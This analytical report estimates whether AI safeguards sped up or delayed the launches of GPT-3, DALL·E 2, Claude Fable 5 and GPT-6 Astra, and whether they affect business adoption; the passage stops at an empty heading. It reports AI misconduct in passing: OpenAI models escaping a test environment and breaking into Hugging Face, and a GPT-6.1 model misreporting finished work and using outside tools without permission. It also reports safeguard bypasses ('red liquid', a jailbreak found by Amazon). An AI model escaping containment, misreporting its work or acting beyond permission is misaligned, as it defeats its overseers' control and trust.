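OpenAI had been charging customers for 13 months when it ended the waitlist, so it wasn't waiting for a way to bill them. Computing costs are harder to rule out as a reason for the timing. OpenAI did not cut its prices until September 2022, when the largest model went from 6 cents to 2 cents per 1,000 tokens, The Decoder reported. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI API Price Changes Sept 1st* attributes the cut to models that had become cheaper to run. The prices therefore don't show that GPT-3 had become much cheaper to run by November 2021, but OpenAI could have kept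 any savings or obtained more chips.

AI21 Labs wrote that "unlike OpenAI's GPT-3, this approach is open to everyone". OpenAI opened GPT-3 about three months later. No public evidence shows that OpenAI was reacting to AI21. It may have cared more about its partner Microsoft, which, as VentureBeat noted, had just launched its own service for selling GPT-3 to large organisations.

AI21 is more useful as evidence of what OpenAI could have done without a content filter. AI21 limited how much text people could generate in its open beta, and its staff reviewed every developer who wanted to serve real traffic. OpenAI already used quotas and reviews, so it could have opened on similar terms months earlier. The terms it adopted when it ended the waitlist in November were similar too. Developers who signed up could experiment with GPT-3 at once but, as Axios reported, still needed OpenAI's approval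 for production-scale applications.

### DALL·E 2 opened in two steps

In April 2022, OpenAI gave 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users access to DALL·E 2, according to its own timeline (OpenAI, 2022). The Decoder reported that the system already filtered written requests and uploaded pictures, and limited how many images each person could make. In May, Jang (2022) announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI had improved the filters and would admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist. In July, OpenAI announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million more people and charge for heavy use.

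| Date in 2022 | Users and prices | Safeguards | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 200 trusted users | Filters on requests and uploads, limits on images per user | |
| May | Up to 1,000 more people a week | Better text filters, better automatic detection of violations | |
| July | A million invitations, 115 extra prompts for $15 | Blocks on realistic faces and public figures, more accurate filters | Midjourney opens to anyone |
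| August | | | Public release of Stable Diffusion |
| September | Open sign-up, over 1.5 million users already | Filters better at rejecting sexual and violent requests, new misuse detection | |

OpenAI widened access more in July than it did by dropping the waitlist in September. At 1,000 people a week, it would have admitted about 9,000 between its May and July announcements. In July it began inviting a million. By September, more than 1.5 million people were already making 2 million images a day, so dropping the waitlist helped only those who were still on it or had never joined.

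OpenAI also gave safety reasons for the July step. It wrote that month that better filters, the blocks on faces and improved monitoring had "helped us gain confidence in the ability to invite more users". But the timeline at the end of the September announcement gives a different explanation, describing the July beta as coming "with pricing, which enabled onboarding over 1 million users".

Pricing mattered because it limited the load on OpenAI's servers. Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?* (2022) reports that company officials had worried about servers melting down if too many people used DALL·E at once, so OpenAI limited preview users to 50 images a day. At that limit, a million people could have requested 50 million images a day. Under the July scheme, each person got 15 free prompts a month after the first month, with four images per prompt. A million people could then generate at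 most about 2 million free images a day, and had to pay for any more. However good its filters were, OpenAI probably could not have invited a million people without some form of rationing. Capacity also stayed tight for some time. In an undated report on an outage, OpenAI wrote that it could not move DALL·E to working machines because of the service's size and "limited capacity".

The safeguards also had to handle more images. During the preview, according to Jang, fewer than 0.05 percent of the images that people downloaded or shared were flagged as possible violations, and human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of the flags. If, for illustration, 0.05 percent of all images were flagged, the 3 million images users made in roughly the first six weeks would have produced about 36 flags a day, and September's 2 million images a day would have produced 1,000. A small team of extra reviewers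 could handle that increase, so better automatic detection was not obviously essential.

The flags don't count the bad images that nobody caught, and a single convincing fake of a politician could have embarrassed OpenAI more than a thousand flagged pictures. This risk is the best argument that filters mattered for DALL·E. But OpenAI began inviting the million people before the filters were hard to get around. Michigan Public reported that users at the time could get past the ban on blood by asking for "red liquid".

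### Did Stable Diffusion force OpenAI's hand?

On 22 August 2022, the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images similar in quality to DALL·E's. Willison (2022) explained in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that people could try it free online, download it to run on their own computers, and use it commercially. Axios described it in *AI-generated images open multiple cans of worms* (2022) as having "way fewer restrictions" than DALL·E, which OpenAI was by then charging for. OpenAI dropped DALL·E's waitlist 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release.

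OpenAI may have been reacting to Stable Diffusion when it removed DALL-E 2's waitlist, but Stable Diffusion can at most have hurried the last step, because OpenAI had been expanding access well before. In May, The Decoder was already expecting a larger rollout that summer, and the million invitations came a month before Stable Diffusion's public release. OpenAI also left its prices unchanged when it removed the waitlist, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022), although a company losing customers to a free rival has a good reason to cut them.

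Midjourney, another image generator, could have influenced the July step. It had opened sign-ups to everyone earlier that month, and Vice described the influx of users as a stress test for the system. The Decoder reported that Midjourney was also cheaper, at $10 for 200 prompts a month.

### How long might OpenAI have waited?

For both products, the acceleration could be zero, because the safeguards may have been ready while OpenAI waited for something else. The upper limit depends on how long OpenAI would have waited without them before a rival's release led it to launch anyway. Google opened Bard a little less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, which gives a rough idea of how long a cautious company takes to react. The table shows the largest possible acceleration under two assumptions about OpenAI's reaction. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows which rivals OpenAI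 took seriously.

| What OpenAI did | Rival that would have forced it | If OpenAI reacted at once | If it took four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened GPT-3, 18 November 2021 | Jurassic-1, August 2021 | 0 | Under 1 month |
| Opened GPT-3, 18 November 2021 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Invited a million people to DALL·E 2, 20 July 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | 1 month | 5 months |
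| Opened DALL·E 2, 28 September 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | 0 | 3 months |

BLOOM was an open language model about the size of GPT-3. According to The Decoder, by late August 2022 a company called Eteria was offering access to it for 4 cents per 1,000 tokens, a third less than OpenAI charged, though Eteria had its own waitlist. This may have put pressure on OpenAI even if AI21 did not.

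The 12-month figure is nevertheless too high to believe. For it to be right, OpenAI would have had to turn customers away for another year rather than settle for a cruder safeguard, even though AI21 had already opened with quotas and manual review. A speedup of zero to three months is more likely for GPT-3, and monitoring deserves more of the credit than the filter. For the July invitations to DALL·E 2, zero to one month seems about right, since OpenAI needed a pricing scheme anyway and would have faced Stable Diffusion five weeks later. For the September opening, the likely speedup is zero to a few weeks. These ranges are judgements about the safeguards that OpenAI added while people waited. If content filters of any kind had been impossible, OpenAI might well have kept DALL·E 2 in a small preview for longer.

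Even then, the public would have had image generators. SiliconANGLE reported that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion blocked some content but could produce realistic faces and pornography. Stable Diffusion came with a safety classifier that users could adjust, according to Cujobay's *Stable Diffusion AI Goes Public* (2022). Hany Farid, an expert on faked images, told KQED that his team needed only an hour to get the model running on one of its own computers. Midjourney opened to everyone before OpenAI sent out its million invitations, so DALL·E's filters did almost nothing to speed up general public access to AI image generators. OpenAI's caution may even have helped its competitors. Michigan Public reports that the long waitlist created excitement, which spurred a free imitation called DALL·E mini.

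OpenAI's records could narrow these ranges a great deal. If a launch plan written before 22 August 2022 already set the opening for late September, Stable Diffusion did not cause the opening. The records should also include the reason for admitting only 1,000 people a week in May, which would show whether the team was short of servers or worried about what the filters missed. Test results for each version of the filter, along with the score OpenAI required before opening, would show when the filter became good enough. For GPT-3, the most useful figures would be the date the monitoring tools went into service and the share of servers that were idle in 2021. If many were idle while developers were on the waitlist, a server shortage did not cause the wait.

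## Do safeguards now decide when the strongest models are released?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they were holding back a powerful new model until they had better safeguards, and each made a model that powerful generally available within ten weeks. The main worry was that the models had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that selling them to anyone might help criminals hack. These cases are better evidence than the waitlists for GPT-3 and DALL·E 2, because both companies said before launch that release depended on safeguards.

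Anthropic had tied a launch to safeguards a year earlier. Its safety policy required stricter protections for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4 through testing, so it launched the model with the stricter protections, including content filters for a narrow range of weapons requests. Without them, Anthropic would have had to keep testing until it could rule out the danger, or hold the model back, under its policy. Having the filters ready probably saved some time, but nobody outside the company knows how long more testing would have taken.

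### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new class of models more powerful than Opus. The organisations, which defend computer systems or run critical software, got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it hoped to offer such abilities to all its users eventually, once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. At the time, it considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

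On 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public after a wait of six to ten weeks, depending on which day in April one counts from. On the same day, the Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

Fable 5's new content filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Fable 5's answers. When a filter detects one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. A question about protein design, for example, will usually get an answer from Opus 4.8. In early data, fewer than 5 percent of sessions switched to Opus 4.8.

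In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This suggests that safeguards were the last requirement it had to meet, since a company has little reason to reassign staff this way to work that isn't delaying the launch.

Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with filters that it knew were too broad. It wrote that its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, so for the time being it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. If Anthropic had been waiting for chips, it could have used the time to make the filters more precise. Accepting overly broad filters to release sooner makes sense mainly when the filters are what is delaying the release.

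Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, gave the same explanation. She told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the company was releasing Fable 5 now "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Her statement is weaker evidence than the April condition because she made it on launch day.

Cost is a rival explanation. For every million tokens, Anthropic charged $10 for text that customers sent to Fable 5 and $50 for text that the model wrote, while Mythos Preview had cost more than twice as much. If prices roughly follow running costs, Anthropic may have been waiting for a version it could afford to serve widely. Capacity was still short in June. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra charge only until 22 June, after which they would have to pay by use until Anthropic had more capacity. Nolan notes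 that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch, which gave it another reason to want a popular new product.

But a chip shortage limits how many requests a company can serve without requiring it to vet who sends them. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview in April to anyone willing to pay more than $20 and $100 per million tokens, and let the price limit demand. It did something similar in June, when it gave customers who paid by use full access at once and rationed access for those on flat-rate plans. The shortage therefore explains the terms of the launch better than its date. The lower price is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because Anthropic might not have wanted a big public launch for a model few people could afford.

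### Nineteen days offline

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

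| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general release | |
| 12 June | Export controls, both models go offline | 0 |
| 26 June | Government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations | 14 |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | 18 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new filter | 19 |

Fable 5 was thus available for only three of its first 22 days. (Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, counts 19 days to the end of the controls, but the dates give 18, and 19 to the model's return.)

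The suspension is the closest we have to a direct measurement of how safeguards affect availability. The underlying model was the same before and after, and Anthropic had already been serving it to the public, so neither further training nor a shortage of chips can explain the gap. During that time, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests in routine programming. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered them extraordinarily strong.

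A reported weakness in the safeguards took a product off the market for 19 days. It is much less certain that the new filter brought it back, because the government and Anthropic were settling several other issues at the same time.

One question was whether the weakness mattered. Anthropic tested less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do what the Amazon report described. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but others could check it because the models were already in use. If the government accepted the result, it had a reason to lift the controls even without a new filter.

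The return of Mythos 5 also counts against giving the filter all the credit. Mythos 5 has its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, yet the government approved it for some users four days before it cleared Fable 5. Those users were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). For them, vetting replaced the filters used for the public. The filter could still have been essential for general release, because Anthropic can't vet everyone.

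Besides the filter, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, share information about serious jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards), set up joint research teams, and provide computing power for government testing. It also began drafting an industry scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Any of these steps might have persuaded officials who wanted more control over future releases and cared little about this weakness.

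Anthropic and the government were already on bad terms. Bove reports that the Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. According to Politico, Amodei had also resisted a request to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. A company with better relations might have faced a shorter suspension or none. Anthropic also had a strong reason to repair the relationship because it had a stock market listing ahead.

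The table below compares the actual return on 1 July with four invented alternatives.

| What would have happened instead | Fable 5 available from | Compared with this, the actual return was |
|---|---|---|
| No new filter, and the controls stay for three more months | 1 October | 92 days earlier |
| No new filter, but the government accepts Anthropic's other promises | 1 July | On the same day |
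| No new filter, and the government frees Fable 5 along with Mythos 5 | 26 June | 5 days later |
| The government never reacts to the Amazon report | Never offline | 19 days later |

The first three rows remove the filter but keep the government's objection, so they show what the filter did. The fourth row removes the objection, so it measures the effect of the government's demand for stronger safeguards.

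Of the first three, something between the first and second seems most likely. The government had given jailbreaks as its reason, and allowing the model's release while the reported jailbreak still worked would have been embarrassing. But three more months is a long time to keep a leading American product from American customers over something that weaker models could also do. The filter may have saved a few days to several weeks. Knowing when Anthropic finished the filter would narrow that range.

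### Did safeguards bring Fable 5 forward or hold it up?

The same uncertainty affects the original launch in June, where it is unclear whether the new filters sped up or delayed general release, as well as by how much. They sped it up if Anthropic or the government would have kept a Mythos-class model from the public until it had adequate safeguards, but building them delayed it if Anthropic would have launched without them.

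A simple formula combines the two cases. Let p be the probability that someone would have kept the model back for lack of safeguards, H the number of weeks it would have stayed back beyond the actual launch date, and s the number of weeks by which Anthropic would have launched sooner if it had not bothered with safeguards. The expected acceleration is:

p·H − (1 − p)·s

The expected speed-up is positive when p is greater than s / (H + s). For illustration, s could be 8 weeks, roughly the wait between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. H could be 12 weeks, assuming Anthropic would have released its model anyway when OpenAI put a competing one on general release in early September. The break-even value of p is then 8/20, or 40 percent. If p is 80 percent, the safeguards brought the launch forward by an expected 8 weeks, while at 20 percent they delayed it by an expected 4.

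The June suspension suggests that p was high. The government acted within three days over a partial failure of strong safeguards, so it probably would not have tolerated a public Mythos-class model without any safeguards. Anthropic's April condition also suggests a high p, as does the money it gave up by selling its best model to so few customers.

But companies do change their rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the training of models it could not control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argues in the revised policy that if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, the world could end up less safe. The same argument could justify releasing a model with weak safeguards once a rival had done so. This makes a very long wait unlikely, but it's a poor reason to expect that Anthropic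 would have launched in April, when it had no rival to respond to.

H depends on which technique we assume was missing. Fable 5's filters extended ones that Anthropic had been running for some time. Without the latest improvements, Anthropic could have used a blunter filter that sent every request related to computer security to Opus 4.8, much as it did with biology. If that would have taken only 4 more weeks, the expected acceleration at a p of 80 percent falls from 8 weeks to about 1.5 weeks. If nobody had invented content filters, H could be much longer than 12 weeks, because OpenAI would have lacked them too and might also have held back its model.

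A reasonable estimate is that the improved filters brought Fable 5's general release forward by one to eight weeks. The range is wide mainly because it's unclear how crude a substitute for them Anthropic would have accepted. If Anthropic's April statement was mainly marketing and the company was really waiting for a cheaper model, the filters either had no effect on the release date or delayed it.

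### OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and expanded its tests of the safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release.

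OpenAI had also paused some training for a different reason, a security breach in July. Other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for customers while engineers secured the research systems. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

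OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was indeed Critical and that its safeguards were now good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It began reaching business customers and subscribers on the most expensive plans the next day (Hall, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Amazon's cloud customers could use it from 8 September (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

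The limited release therefore lasted about a day for some customers, compared with at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos class. Subscribers to the expensive Pro plan still complained that corporate security customers got Astra first, and Altman admitted that the launch was messy, according to IT之家's *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱* (2026). OpenAI compensated paying users with a reset of their usage limits for each day they went without the model.

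The delay may have been shorter or longer than 27 days, because OpenAI never published the original launch date and Astra might not have been ready on 7 August anyway. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release "over the past several weeks". Altman told Fox Business that the new safety standard was why the model "took us a while to get it out" (*OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*). A delay of two to six weeks would fit these statements and the two-week training pause.

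As with Fable 5, the demand for stronger safeguards delayed Astra, and better techniques shortened the delay. The two effects are harder to separate for Astra because much of the extra work concerned OpenAI's own laboratory. Isolating test machines and watching models during training may prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but customers never see these measures. The time they took doesn't belong in an estimate for refusal training or content filters, which are separate techniques.

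OpenAI reported that Astra itself refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to jailbreak it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Adding a filter that caught 95 percent of what got past the refusals would cut this to about 4 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that works once can be used again, and a trick that fools the model may also fool the filter. Still, the calculation suggests that refusal training alone could not have met OpenAI's standard and that the company also needed filters and monitoring.

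Monitoring may also have slowed adoption by taking up chips that could have served customers. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the models it watched during research. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company extended a similar system to customers' use of Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost". If the overhead there were also 20 percent, the same chips could serve about a sixth fewer requests. When chips are scarce, a safeguard that makes a launch possible can therefore also reduce how much the company can sell at launch.

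It's hard to say how long OpenAI would have waited without adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that by 10 August OpenAI was already saying it would release Astra eventually, so a world in which Astra never launches is the wrong comparison. OpenAI was also rewriting the policy that defined which safeguards were adequate. Fable 5 had been back on sale since 1 July, and Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the same price for Astra, which suggests that the two models were competing for the same customers.

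In August, Anthropic and OpenAI both treated safeguards as a way to let work continue, though they seemed to disagree for a few days about whether safeguards could replace a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had published a 186-page report arguing that its safeguards made pausing unnecessary, just before OpenAI described its own pause. OpenAI stopped some work until it had more safeguards. Safety techniques could therefore speed up deployment by letting a company avoid a pause it would otherwise have to take, and this effect would not appear in any launch announcement.

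Other people quoted in the article doubted that safeguards alone would decide the length of such pauses. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said their length would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check whether a model is aligned. He also thought that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. If he is right, skipping the safeguards would also have delayed OpenAI's next model, because fewer researchers would have been left to develop it.

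### The model that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's first release, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had been aiming for an October launch. GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026).

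Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become less honest about what it had and had not done. It had also become more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to work on making later, more capable models safer instead.

This is the clearest case of a company holding back a model that was otherwise nearly ready to sell, and it makes it more believable that other models would have been held back without safety techniques. A better training method could have kept the October release on schedule, which would have sped up deployment by the entire wait for a replacement.

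But OpenAI gave up less by cancelling GPT-6.1 than it would have by cancelling Astra. Customers could already buy Astra, so OpenAI lost only the extra sales that a somewhat better model would have brought. OpenAI might also have cancelled GPT-6.1 even if it cared only about sales, because a business that asks an AI agent to update its accounts will not want one that falsely reports the job as done or signs up for an outside service without asking. A content filter that blocks harmful requests would hardly have helped, since these faults could appear while the model was doing ordinary work. They are closer to the problem RLHF was meant to fix, that models did not do what their users wanted.

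### Models that staff would never release

By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to doubt that any available safeguards would be enough. Drawing on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

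OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. Neither company committed in its reply to withholding any particular model from customers, and both have released models they had earlier held back. The employees' views are therefore better evidence about the state of the safeguards than about what the companies will do.

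If the employees are right, better safety techniques might have no effect on launch dates for a while. Suppose a company will release a model only if its safeguards stop 99.99 percent of serious attacks, and the best available safeguards stop 99 percent. A new technique that raises this to 99.9 percent would prevent nine tenths of the attacks that now succeed, but the company still wouldn't release the model. If another technique then raised the rate to 99.99 percent, people would credit it with the launch, although it wouldn't have been enough without the earlier one.

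Anthropic's point about internal use matters to anyone who wants this estimate because they worry about the speed of AI development. A model that never reaches customers can still write code and run experiments for the company that built it, so withholding it delays revenue but may do little to delay the next model. OpenAI's August pause, by contrast, also stopped internal work, including training, so it could slow development as well as sales.

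Holding models back also means that a future safety technique could speed up deployment more than earlier ones did. When the filters of 2021 and 2022 arrived, image generators and language models with few restrictions were about to become available anyway. If Anthropic and OpenAI now build up a stock of finished models that they consider too risky to sell, the first safeguard that satisfies them could let them release several at once, each sooner than they otherwise would have.

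## Do businesses and governments require safety techniques before they buy?

Any business can buy a model once it is on general release, but many take months to decide and some never do. A common argument is that businesses adopt AI only when they trust it. If safety techniques create that trust, they could have sped up business adoption even where they didn't change the launch date.

"Trust" can mean several things. Suppose a bank is considering a chatbot to answer customers' questions about mortgages. Its security staff want to know whether conversations could leak. Its mortgage advisers worry that the chatbot will quote the wrong interest rate, and its lawyers ask who pays if a customer relies on that rate and sues. Its press office fears that the chatbot will insult somebody or explain how to forge a payslip.

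These are worries about data security, accuracy, legal liability and harmful output. RLHF, refusal training and content filters mainly address harmful output. RLHF can also improve accuracy, for example by making the chatbot more likely to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, though letting it look up the bank's current rates would probably help more. None of the three techniques prevents data leaks or determines who is legally liable. A survey finding that firms worry about "trust in AI" is therefore weak evidence about their demand for safety techniques.

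"Trust" can also refer to a company's policy on adverts. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, says Anthropic set itself apart "on trust" after OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep Claude free of adverts, a promise that a company can keep without any safety technique.

### What the written rules ask for

The US government is a large buyer that publishes its requirements. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told federal agencies what to require when they buy large language models. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, and his memo carries out President Trump's executive order against "woke AI". The memo requires models to be truthful when users want facts, and politically neutral unless the user asks for something else.

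Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test results
- help for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles, for which a general inbox is enough

A vendor could supply all four for a model with no refusal training and no filters.

The memo mentions safety filters only in a longer list of optional questions, where an agency that wants more information may ask what kinds of output the vendor's filters block. The purpose is to check for bias, so a vendor may have to justify its filters but doesn't have to show that it has any. The memo's accuracy requirement is stronger, because agencies should write contracts that they can end if a vendor refuses to correct violations, and an untruthful model would be a violation. That gives vendors a reason to use RLHF or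 anything else that makes answers more truthful.

The memo gave agencies three months to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory rules for its own purchases in May. It is less clear how strictly the government applies the principles. A writer for Lawfare reports that civil society groups, including the writer's own, warned the budget office that buying xAI's Grok would break the order on neutrality.

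Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) mentions earlier memos from April 2025 that also made agencies update their contract terms. Those memos require agencies to test AI before using it for high-impact decisions and to keep people overseeing it. They restrict vendors' use of private government data to train commercial models. So they cover data security and some kinds of accuracy, but leave the choice of safety technique to the vendor.

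European law comes closer to naming techniques. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to the companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act doesn't say how to reduce the risks, but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives examples, which include filtering a model's inputs and outputs and training it to refuse certain requests. A developer would find it hard to follow the code without using at least one of these two techniques. The EU's voluntary model contract clauses for public buyers include requirements for risk management, documentation, human oversight and adequate accuracy, but they don't prescribe a technique either.

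Private buyers often ask whether a vendor meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. To certify a vendor, auditors check whether it has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and keeps records. They don't test how its model behaves, such as how often it helps someone commit forgery.

Insurers could create demand for particular techniques by charging less for models with good filters, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. Some have instead excluded AI altogether. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions apply whether or not a model has filters, so they give buyers no reason to prefer one that does. Even without exclusions, the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a very large disaster, as Anthropic warned investors (Nolan, 2026,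 *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

| Source of the requirement | What it asks for | Does it name refusal training or filters? |
|---|---|---|
| US memo, December 2025 | Documents, truthful and neutral answers | Filters, as something to disclose if asked |
| US memos, April 2025 | Testing, human oversight, data terms | No |
| EU AI Act | Documents, and risk reduction for the most powerful models | No |
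| EU code of practice | Ways to reduce serious risks | Both, as examples |
| EU model contract clauses | Risk management, oversight, accuracy | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A system for managing AI | No |
| Insurers' exclusions | Nothing, since they remove cover | No |

Cloud platforms supply filters even when no rule requires them. Microsoft's Azure has applied filters for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content to OpenAI's models by default, and customers needed Microsoft's approval to switch them off. Amazon has offered similar filters that customers choose to add. Microsoft may have decided that most businesses want filtering, or it may have wanted to protect its reputation. The share of Amazon's customers who add a filter would be better evidence of demand, because customers who keep Microsoft's default may never have thought about it.

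The written rules therefore require documents for a sale far more often than they require safety techniques. They may still create some demand for those techniques indirectly. A vendor that must publish its test results has a reason to improve them, and a buyer who reads that a model often helps with fraud can pick another. But a missing document can delay a sale even when the safeguards are excellent, and better safety research does not shorten that delay.

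### How many more firms could safety techniques win over?

Official statistics suggest that most firms that don't use AI have more ordinary reasons than safety concerns. When the US Census Bureau asked businesses in 2023 and 2024 why they had no plans to use AI, the most common answer was that it didn't apply to their business. In a survey covering 2023, the UK's Office for National Statistics found that the three most common barriers were difficulty identifying a use for AI (39 percent of firms), cost (21 percent) and a lack of skills (16 percent).

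Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms why they don't use AI only if they have considered using it, which leaves out firms that never saw a use for it. Lack of expertise has been the leading reason among those asked. Data protection and unclear legal consequences are separate answers. The answer closest to a concern about harmful output is "ethical considerations", but a firm could also choose that because it worries about replacing its staff.

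A simple calculation gives a ceiling on how many more firms a safety technique could win over:

extra firms = share not using AI × share of those citing harmful output × share of those whose concern the technique removes

The table is illustrative. It assumes that 75 percent of firms don't use AI and that adoption grows by 6 percentage points a year. For harmful output, the ceiling uses 16 percent, the figure for the third most common barrier in the British survey. That is generous, because harmful output was not among the top three. The other inputs are invented.

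| | Ceiling | Middle case | Low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms not using AI | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Share of those citing harmful output | 16% | 5% | 2% |
| Share of those whose concern the technique removes | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| **Extra firms that could adopt AI** | **12%** | **1.9%** | **0.4%** |
| Time for ordinary growth to add as many | 24 months | 4 months | 3 weeks |

Even the middle case is probably too high, because a firm can have several reasons not to buy. A bakery that fears offensive answers and also has no use for a chatbot won't buy one after the answers improve. As with launch dates, removing an obstacle speeds up adoption only if no others remain. If harmful output is the only obstacle for one in five of the firms that cite it, the middle case falls from about four months to three weeks.

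A more serious limitation of the calculation is that firms answer these surveys in a world where RLHF, refusal training and filters already exist. Their answers therefore show what better safeguards might add, not what would happen if the existing ones disappeared. A bank that bought a chatbot in 2024 because it came with filters is not counted among the non-users. To estimate the contribution of existing safeguards, researchers would have to ask current users whether they would have bought the same product without them. If 25 percent of firms use AI and one in ten of those would not have bought it without safeguards, the difference is 2.5 percent of all firms, or five months of growth at the same rate. The delay would be shorter than that because some of those firms would have bought a separate filter or kept the chatbot away from the public.

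Counting firms equally can also mislead, because a small share of customers can bring in most of the revenue. According to Sacra, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026. Together they brought in $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of its revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Around 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, about $230 each. Large organisations are also more likely to have a legal department that asks about harmful output. If a few hundred banks and insurers waited for better filters, sales could fall substantially while official adoption rates barely changed.

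### Did safety win Anthropic its customers?

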